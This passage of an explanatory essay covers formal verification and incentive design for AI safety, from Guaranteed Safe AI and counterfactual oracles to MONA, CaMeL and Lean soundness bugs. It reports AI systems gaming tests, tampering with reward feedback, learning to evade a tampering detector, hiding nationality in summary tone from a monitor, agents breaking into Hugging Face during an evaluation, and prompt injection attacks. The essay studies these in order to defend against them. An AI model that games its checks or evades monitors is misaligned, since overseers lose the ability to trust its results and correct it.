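Devices with answers fixed in advance therefore win at most 75% of the time, while devices that measure entangled particles can win about 85%. A score well above 75% shows that nobody fixed all the answers beforehand, even if the eavesdropper built the devices. In the security proof, the score sets a limit on what she can know about the key.

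The method still assumes that the inputs are random and that the devices do not secretly transmit their answers. It is also much harder to use, because lost particles tend to lower the score.

### A procedure for checking assumptions

These cases suggest how to examine a proof before relying on it:

1. List the assumptions. Besides those in the theorem, the list should include the specification, the software that checks the proof, the code around the verified part, and the order and timing of events. Glitches in masked chips came from an assumption about timing. It also helps to remove a known protection from the model and see whether the known attack reappears.
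2. Ask which assumptions the optimizer can influence. A phone's fourth message may rarely get lost by accident, but an attacker can block it every time. The accident rate is then irrelevant.
3. Test those assumptions by searching for ways to break them. Duplicating and dropping messages deliberately is more informative than running the system on a good network for a year. If an assumption fails, designers can remove the optimizer's influence, strengthen the proof so that it no longer needs the assumption, or monitor the assumption while the system runs.
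4. Measure what remains. If nobody can influence an event and it hasn't occurred in *n* independent trials, its probability is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, since a higher probability would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time.

The remaining risks can be added up. If a proof depends on five assumptions and each fails with probability at most 1 in 1,000, the chance that any of them fails is at most 1 in 200, whether or not the failures are independent. This bound doesn't cover assumptions that nobody listed. The only evidence about those is how thoroughly competent people have searched for them. For the Wi-Fi handshake, 14 years without a successful attack turned out to be weak evidence.

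### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring this kind of proof for AI systems whose failure could be catastrophic. In this approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

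For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather, the car's own parts and the people around it. The specification might be a ranked set of rules about collisions and traffic law. Monitors would check the model's assumptions during each journey. If an assumption failed, the car would switch to a backup system with fewer rules and weaker assumptions.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance. They say a car that drives a million miles without a test driver's intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. This is somewhat optimistic, because a car that fails at exactly that rate would complete the test without an intervention 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, the test only rules out rates above about three failures per million miles. They also point out that even a sound estimate could become outdated if human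 drivers grew more aggressive around such cars.

Dalrymple and colleagues' specification differs from an ordinary reward because a system must be able to satisfy it completely. Once the system has done so, it gains nothing by optimizing further, which relieves the optimization pressure. But this works only if the specification is right, and they acknowledge that a measurable proxy for "harm" would be open to Goodhart failure.

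### Objections to Guaranteed Safe AI

Some people doubt that anyone could model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for *n* steps in the model will do so in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*

With *ε* equal to one in a million, this is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million.

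The calculation is correct, but *ε* has to hold for the steps the AI system actually takes. An estimate based on ordinary behaviour may be far too low, because a search for plans that pass verification can favour those that depend on the model's errors, as happened with PILOT4. The system also changes the world the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so the world model is the first place to look for assumptions the optimizer can influence.

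Because human behaviour is hard to predict, they suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety for every one. As in robust engineering design, the hard part is choosing the set, since one wide enough to cover whatever people might do may leave no useful action that is provably safe.

They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow. A system that steals money has to predict how the bank's software will respond, but not what happens to the bank's customers, whereas a safety proof has to cover every effect the specification mentions. An accurate model might also exist only inside the AI system, in a form nobody can check.

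Their most general reply is that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They are right, and the Wi-Fi case shows why explicit beliefs are valuable. Once researchers had written down when a device installs its key, they could test repairs against that description. But making assumptions explicit doesn't make them accurate enough to justify the work of producing the proof.

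Some critics also object to the specification, saying that nobody can define harm precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal objective, and that better AI will help people write and criticize specifications. They also list narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. Proving that seems much more achievable than proving that a general assistant never causes harm. But a proof about a list of known sequences wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

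Verification currently takes a lot of expert work, even for simple software. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems will do most of it. People wouldn't have to trust those systems, since a program of a few hundred lines can check a finished proof. This is probably the strongest part of the proposal, although the false approvals from IronFleet's tools show that the software around a small checker also needs testing. However, their definition is loose enough to accept a guarantee that an estimate of the risk will converge given unlimited computation, which by itself doesn't limit the risk on the day of release.

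### The Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple led an attempt to put these ideas into practice through the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme planned to fund one team to develop the machine learning it needed, with a budget that DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists as £18 million. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In November 2025, the programme's leadership explained that a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable because they expected progress in frontier AI to provide many of the capabilities soon "by default" (ARIA, 2025). The decision leaves the programme dependent on AI systems that others build, but it doesn't show that the approach had failed.

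Dalrymple himself now doubts the timing. In January 2026 he told *The Guardian*, as reported in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, that the science needed to make advanced AI systems reliable was "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He recommended controlling and mitigating the harm as the next best option.

Nora Ammann has since taken over the programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, and a plan to turn the programme's tools into open infrastructure. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices. This aim is much narrower than proving a general AI system safe, but more realistic, because engineers can specify what a program should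 do far more exactly than anyone can specify harm.

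## Removing the optimizer's influence on its own evaluation

In AI training, an optimizer can often influence its own evaluation. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. It could earn high ratings by being useful, or by gradually making the user easier to please. Designers can penalize such manipulation only where they recognize it. Alternatively, they can arrange the training so that the system gets no reward for changing the evaluator.

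A small causal diagram shows what they have to change:

action → work → score

action → evaluator → score

Each arrow means that changing one thing can change the next. Good work earns a high score through the upper path, so designers want to keep that path. They can cut the lower path at either arrow. If they remove the arrow from action to evaluator, the system can't change the evaluator. If they remove the arrow from evaluator to score, for example by scoring with a saved copy of the evaluator, the system can still change the original, but doing so doesn't affect the score. Either way, the score is *causally independent* of the action along that path.

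Causal independence differs from the statistical independence that the radio engineers needed, and neither implies the other. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain from the season:

forecast ← season → rain

The forecast and the rain are statistically dependent, but changing the forecast wouldn't change the weather. With a one-time pad, it is the other way round:

message → ciphertext ← key

In a one-time pad, flipping a bit of the message always flips a bit of the ciphertext, but the random key keeps their mutual information at zero, so zero mutual information doesn't rule out causal influence. Designers of an evaluation need causal independence. A system's behaviour may correlate closely with its evaluator's standards because the system has learned them, and this is harmless as long as the system can't profit from changing those standards.

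An earlier form of this idea in computer security is *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). As SRI defines it, one part of a system does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence the information the other part later receives. For a deterministic machine, one can check this by deleting all the first part's commands from a history and seeing whether the second part's outputs stay the same. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* similarly distinguishes information flow, which involves causation, from information sharing.

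If an AI system could not influence its evaluator at all, the evaluation would be useless, because the evaluator has to see the system's work. Designers therefore have to block some paths of influence and keep others.

### Scoring rules that reward honest forecasts

A *scoring rule* rewards a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens. It is *strictly proper* if the forecaster's expected score is highest only when the forecast matches the forecaster's beliefs. The quadratic rule is an example. If the forecaster reports a probability *q*, the score is

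−(*y* − *q*)²

where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that the probability is *p* expects a score of

−(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is *q* = *p*. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a score of −0.21 from reporting 70% and −0.25 from reporting 90%. This criterion is stronger because the honest report is best for every possible belief, so the forecaster can't find a better one by searching harder.

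The proof treats *p* as fixed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes this, and that McCarthy stated the assumption in 1956 as nobody involved being able to influence the event.

A public forecast about a bank can break the assumption. Suppose the bank has a 20% chance of failing if the forecaster says nothing or reports 0%, and each percentage point in the forecast scares enough depositors to add 0.75 percentage points to the true risk.

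| Forecast | True chance of failure | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −0.20 |
| 80% | 80% | −0.16 |
| 100% | 95% | −0.05 |

Only the 80% forecast is honest, in the sense that the forecaster still believes it after publishing it. But a forecast of 100% scores best, because publishing it makes a bank run nearly certain and therefore easy to predict. The scoring rule rewards the forecaster for a false report and for helping to cause the run.

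Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such an honest forecast a *fixed point*. They show that when forecasts influence outcomes, the reports with the highest expected scores generally misstate the forecaster's beliefs. For events with two outcomes, other scoring rules can bring the best report as close as one likes to a fixed point, provided the forecast's influence is bounded. One suitable rule pays

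e^(*kq*)/*k* + e^(*kq*)(*y* − *q*)

If a one-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most *L* points, calculus shows the best report is within *L*/*k* of the true probability. With *k* = 100, the forecaster in the bank example would report 83%, and the true risk would be 82.25%. But the expected payment for that report would be more than 30 orders of magnitude larger than for a report of 0%. The bank would also probably still fail, so an accurate forecast can be harmful.

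Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no such repair exists for more than two outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but the model also includes audits.

### An oracle that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer

Instead of changing the scoring rule, designers can cut the path from the forecast to the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, do this for an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume pessimistically that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

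1. People ask about something that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle answers, and a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone.
3. If the process hides the answer, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

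An answer can therefore influence people or earn a reward, but not both. In the bank example, the oracle would report 20%, the risk when nobody reads a forecast. Publishing that answer would raise the true risk to 35%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were kept hidden, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8, while a forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate once published. The experiment shows that the oracle predicts what would happen if its forecast stayed hidden, but it doesn't test whether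 the design prevents manipulation by a more capable system.

The design also restricts what people can ask and how fast the oracle learns:

- If the process hides one answer in 100, the oracle needs about 100 questions for each one it learns from.
- People can't usefully ask whether a medical treatment works unless somebody will test it even when the answer stays hidden.
- After a hidden answer, they can't put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle might otherwise predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.
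- The automatic scorer must be impossible to manipulate, because the oracle would gain by fooling it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the oracle's answers are hidden only in the model it uses for planning. People could then read every real answer, but the answers would depend on that model's accuracy. The paper also points out that a self-fulfilling prophecy is especially unwelcome when people ask about future risks, since they want to prevent what the oracle predicts.

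Another proposal from Armstrong and O'Rourke, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits influence by letting the system choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. A yes or no is unlikely to persuade anyone to release the system. But if two oracles each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer, the full answer may be dangerous even though each half is safe, so checking the halves separately isn't enough, as with the radio and power signals.

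### Asking about an action the system did not take

Many AI systems have to act while people are evaluating them. Uesato and colleagues therefore separate the action a system takes from the action people judge. In their setting, a supervisor gives each action an approval score that reflects its long-term consequences. Ordinarily, the system learns from the score for the action it took, so an action that corrupts the feedback can reinforce itself. With *decoupled approval*, the system draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

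Suppose the system chooses equally often between working, which deserves a score of 1, and tampering, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to any score given at the time. Ordinarily it receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, half the questions about each action come while the system is tampering, which adds an average of 5 to both scores. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, so the system learns to work.

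The proof uses the same cancellation. It assumes that approval is accurate and that corruption adds the same amount whatever the question, so it fails if an action raises only the scores for itself. If tampering added 10 only to the scores for questions about tampering, and the system tampered half the time, those scores would average 5, compared with 1 for working. If the system tampered only 1% of the time, they would average 0.1 and it would still learn to work. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method often still works for this reason, but they haven't proved it.

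They tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. Two blocks store the feedback as the distance between them, so the agent can corrupt it by moving a block. These are the results for one of their tasks, with the approval methods trained by policy gradients, a standard learning algorithm:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
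|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval for the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came with the switch to approval, under which the agent learned only from the score for each action and had no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper. Compared with secure feedback, adding decoupling then gave the same level of tampering and about 7% less reward. With another algorithm, Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

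The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards. The experiment therefore supports decoupling when approval is accurate, but doesn't show that people can provide accurate approval. This may be harder when they have to judge actions whose results they never see.

### Ignoring effects through a protected path

Designers sometimes know which part of the world a system shouldn't exploit, even if they can't say what that part should be like. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

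In a causal diagram, a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. A *path-specific objective* builds on this theorem and removes the path by calculating the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action.

In a toy example of a path-specific objective, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1. A short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. The path-specific objective evaluates the agent's actions as if the person stayed on the short route, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route. Designers don't have to anticipate pushing and write a penalty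 for it, but they have to accept a measured reward of 1 instead of 10.

The researchers also simulated a recommendation system whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Ordinary training gradually made users' tastes more predictable. Path-specific training slowed this drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

But even random recommendations caused some drift, so removing the incentive to change people's tastes doesn't stop a system from changing them as a side effect. If the articles that interest a user most also happen to radicalize that user, an accurate recommender may cause harm without any incentive to do so. Statistical dependence can therefore still matter after designers have cut the causal path.

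The method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning side effects are unlikely to harm it. The researchers acknowledge that stability seems hard to prove. Designers also need to estimate what would have happened under the default action. Experiments alone generally can't determine this over several steps, so the estimate relies on a simulator or further assumptions.

### Rewarding one step at a time

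A system that acts over many steps can use early actions to prepare a later exploit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the reward for such preparation. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to all the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", reinforces it according to

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. No path then leads from the action through later states to the reward that reinforces it. The system can still learn long plans, but mainly ones whose steps look useful to the overseer.

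In the most informative test, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash judged synthetic loan applications. It first summarized each application, with a monitor penalizing any reference to nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application using only its summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

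Ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties. The model had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and then to use that tone in its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its performance.

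In a coding experiment, the model wrote test cases and then a program that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. Under MONA, it wrote more varied tests, and its programs did better on tests it didn't control. But the researchers had told the model to program badly to leave room for training to improve it, so the size of the effect may not carry over to normal training.

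Another experiment used a simple grid world in which an agent was supposed to push only one box into a hole. Ordinary training taught it to block a camera and push in two boxes. MONA prevented this behavior, and also reversed it in an agent that had already learned it.

The approval must not depend on the action's consequences. When approval was based on the decisions that a separate, unchanging model made from each loan summary, the summaries again encoded nationality, because they could now affect the reward through that model's decisions.

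MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. They prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly measures how well the expert would do after each action. Ordinary training will still usually earn more measured reward than MONA. In early 2025 they judged MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

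### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and people can read it for signs of reward hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. If a grader penalized suspicious reasoning, a model could earn more reward by changing how its reasoning reads without changing its behavior. The reasoning would then be less useful as evidence of reward hacking.

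The penalty for tampering in REALab had a similar effect. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught an earlier agent in nearly every episode, then penalized a new agent whenever the detector found tampering. The new agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cutoff.

The loan experiment seems to show the same thing, but it is weaker evidence. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The penalty may therefore not have caused the concealment, though it didn't prevent it.

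Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes only the direct pressure on that reasoning. The same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers may still change how the model reasons. The grader may also approve a bad answer that the reasoning would have exposed. Developers accept that risk to keep the reasoning as a separate check.

### Keeping untrusted text from steering an agent

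Removing paths of influence can also protect an AI agent from outsiders. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, defends against such attacks without relying on the language model to recognize them. It turns the user's request into a plan in a restricted form of Python before any untrusted text can affect the plan. An interpreter then carries out the plan, labeling data by origin and checking a security policy before each tool call.

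Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's email. An attacker who has altered the email can't make the agent delete files, because the plan contains no such step. The attacker could substitute a different address, but a policy can forbid sending private data to an address from an untrusted source. This resembles noninterference, except that it protects the choice of steps while letting untrusted text supply some of the data. By contrast, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

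The protection depends on the interpreter and on someone writing suitable policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that even restricted Python has features, such as exception handling, that prevent strong guarantees about where information flows, and it recommends a simpler language designed for security. A fixed plan is also awkward for a request such as "do whatever this email asks", where the user wants the steps to come from outside text. The method also doesn't ensure that untrusted text is true, so if an attacker changes the figures in a document, the agent's summary may repeat them.

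### Mistakes the evaluator still makes

Cutting a path prevents a system from profiting by corrupting its evaluation, but it doesn't correct the mistakes the evaluator already makes. Suppose a system has three options:

| Option | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write a careful report | 8 | 8 |
| Write a flattering report | 5 | 9 |
| Tamper with the score | 0 | 100 |

Without protection, the system tampers, and people lose 8 compared with the careful report. If the designers prevent tampering, the system writes the flattering report, and people lose 3. That is a large improvement, but a wider search might find a worse report that flatters them even more.

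MONA does not solve this problem either. In the coding test, a model could, in a single step, write a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. The theorem behind MONA also allows an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making a bad action look promising.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with methods that improve the overseer's judgement and making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. Small steps are easier to arrange for a weak system than for a very capable one. A very capable system might do serious harm in a single step, and nobody knows how small its steps would have to be.

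## Rewarding AI systems with tests and with formal proofs

When an AI system writes a program or a piece of mathematics, developers can avoid many of the mistakes human graders make by having a computer check the work. They train current models on two kinds of automatic reward. A *test suite* runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. A *proof checker* accepts only a valid step-by-step derivation of a stated theorem, such as the theorem that a program is correct for every input.

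### A function that pretends to sort

Suppose a developer asks a model to write a function that sorts lists of numbers, and rewards the model when the function passes ten tests. The model can earn the full reward by writing a function that only stores the ten answers. If one of the tests is (3, 1, 2), the function looks up (1, 2, 3), but it returns any list that isn't in the tests unchanged.

Fresh random inputs would expose this trick. The developer doesn't need to know the answers in advance, because a short program can check that each output is in order and has the same items as the input. But random tests cover only a sample of possible inputs, so they can easily miss a rare failure.

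To use a proof checker, the developer writes a *specification*, an exact statement of what the function must do. For every list *x*, the output *f*(*x*) must be

1. ordered, so that no item is smaller than the one before it, and
2. a permutation of *x*, with the same items, each occurring the same number of times.

The model must supply both a function and a proof that it meets the specification. The lookup table gets no reward because it doesn't meet the specification, so there is no valid proof that it does. The specification also rules out every wrong output, since it allows only one answer for each list, with the smallest item first, the next smallest second, and so on.

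If the developer forgets the word "permutation", a function that returns an empty list for every input meets the specification, since an empty list has no items out of order. Weaker repairs leave other loopholes. For the input (2, 1, 1), the correct output is (1, 1, 2), but each of these wrong ones is in order and meets the stated condition:

| Condition added to "ordered" | Wrong output that passes |
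|---|---|
| None | |
| Same length as the input | (0, 0, 0) |
| Same length, and every item comes from the input | (1, 1, 1) |
| Same length, and the same distinct items | (1, 2, 2) |
| Permutation of the input | None |

Even the full specification doesn't cover speed. A function could meet it by trying every ordering of the list until it found a sorted one. Twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, and checking them at a billion per second would take up to 77 years. The developer could require a time limit in the theorem or measure the function's speed.

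Rewarding a model only for code it can prove correct may also give it too little reward to learn from early in training, since a correct sorting function earns nothing without a proof. Partial credit is much easier to give with a test suite.

### Models that game coding tests

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how readily language models exploit tests. It alters coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass, which means any pass involves cheating. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. These results suggest that a weak test suite becomes less trustworthy as models become more capable, though they don't show how often models cheat when an honest solution would also pass.

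Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. R&D World gives the three estimates that resulted:

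| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removed the data for several of the longest tasks, so the confidence interval for that estimate, the middle of the three, ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gives the lowest estimate, but it isn't necessarily the most accurate, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.

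In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Tests that reject correct work

A test suite can also reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model has to change the code, and tests decide whether it succeeded. OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark after an audit of 138 problems that models often failed (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

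Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE bench Verified benchmark is contaminated* reports that 59.4% of the 138 audited problems were flawed. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark even if every other problem was sound. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific function names that the task description never mentioned, and in 18.8% they checked for unrelated features. The audit also found that models reproduced the original fixes exactly, which suggests that the fixes were in their training data.

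OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole benchmark, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable as stated. Some of these tasks had tests that could be passed only by using the exact class names the original programmers had chosen. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models were copying fixes from the projects' stored histories.

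Flawed tasks do more harm in training than in a benchmark, where they mostly make models look less capable than they are. In training, a task whose tests reject every reasonable solution resembles an ImpossibleBench task, because a model can earn the reward only by cheating, remembering the original fix or making a lucky guess. If 30% of training tasks were like this, the model would regularly practice all three. Developers who want to reduce reward hacking therefore have good reason to remove tests that are too strict as well as tests that are too lenient.

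### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a language for writing both programs and proofs, and much of the recent work on AI and mathematics uses it. It treats a statement as a *type*, a kind of data such as "number" or "text", and a proof of that statement as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

A part of Lean called the *kernel* checks that all these pieces fit together, much as an ordinary compiler checks that a program never passes text to a function that needs a number. The kernel needs only the finished proof, so a model can find it by guessing, using unreliable software or searching for a year. If the kernel is correct, every proof it accepts is valid, however long the model searched.

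Anyone relying on the result still has to check how it was proved. In unfinished work, a Lean author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. An author can also add *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest authors, who may make mistakes, and for malicious ones, who may try to deceive the reader. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. That is the right default when proofs are rewarded, since training favours whatever gets accepted.

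The available checks protect against progressively more determined deception:

| Check | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted this proof | An earlier result that the proof uses may contain "sorry" |
| List of axioms | Reveals "sorry" and any unusual axioms | Code in the submission may have added a theorem without checking it |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | An attacker can damage the stored files or change what the theorem means |
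| SafeVerify | Also compares the theorem with a separate file that states what the author had to prove | It still reads files that the author's code may have corrupted |
| Comparator | Builds the submission in an isolated environment, then checks an exported copy outside it | The kernel, the isolation or the stated theorem may be wrong |

SafeVerify and Comparator both need a trusted "challenge" file that states the theorem without a proof. According to Comparator's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, the author of the submission repeats the theorem with a proof, and the user lists the axioms that the proof may use. SafeVerify allows only Lean's three standard axioms. According to its Reservoir page, it has been used to verify some submissions to the leaderboard of PutnamBench, a set of competition problems.

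### False theorems that passed

A *soundness bug* is a flaw that lets a checker accept a false statement. One such bug is enough to prove anything. Suppose the checker accepts both A and not-A. A implies "A or C" for any statement C, and not-A rules out A, which proves C. A faulty test usually affects one task, while a soundness bug could let a model earn the reward on every theorem in its training set.

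Several flaws in Lean's proof checking were reported in 2026. In January, Hanson and GasStationManager (2026) discussed a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that got past both lean4checker and SafeVerify. On July 22, the Lean developers fixed a kernel bug. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). An attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect people who used Comparator.

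The next bug did affect them. The Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. It relied on a mistake in how the kernel handled certain complicated data types. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and the developers pushed a fix within about an hour of his report.

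Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Nanoda, an independently written checker, had accepted the disproof too. As The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains, Nanoda had a different, unrelated bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs. A second checker is excellent protection against accidents. If each checker wrongly accepted one false proof in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. This calculation doesn't apply when somebody is searching for a proof that both checkers would wrongly accept.

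The developers then examined the kernel more thoroughly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists a dozen kernel changes, including a fix for another soundness bug that could get past Comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a false proof that didn't involve the kernel. Lean can speed up a calculation by running compiled code and accepting the answer as an axiom. For one function that extracts part of a text, an extremely large starting position should have given an empty result under the mathematical definition, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits derived a contradiction from the two answers, and then derived the theorem from the contradiction. The editor showed its usual check marks, but the list of axioms showed that the proof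 relied on compiled code. A developer who allowed only the three standard axioms would have rejected it.

These bugs matter more for training than for ordinary mathematics. Rute (2025) wrote that AI systems had rarely produced misleading Lean proofs. Baliuka (2026) hadn't heard of any language model cheating on benchmarks this way, but thought that models might in time, especially if developers trained them on the checker's feedback. Since then, people have found two of the bugs above while working with versions of GPT-5.6. Developers can therefore no longer assume that such bugs are too obscure for a model to find, although these discoveries don't show that a model in training has exploited one by itself.

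Repairing a checker is still more promising than repairing a test suite. The checker is supposed to implement one fixed logic, so each fix removes a difference between the program and a known definition, and anyone can run old proofs through the corrected version. Repairs to a test suite never reach a point where it is complete, because it can always miss some wrong program. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a second checker for Lean, written in Lean itself, with a proof that parts of it are correct, and the work has uncovered one soundness bug. Fixing a checker doesn't undo what a model learned while it was earning rewards through the bug, so developers would also have to retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

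### Proving the wrong statement

A flawless checker can still accept a proof of something that nobody wanted to know. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy

*x*^*n* + *y*^*n* = *z*^*n*

for any whole number *n* greater than 2. If somebody forgets to write "positive", the formal statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. This mistake is fairly safe, since a sound checker will accept no proof and someone will probably investigate.

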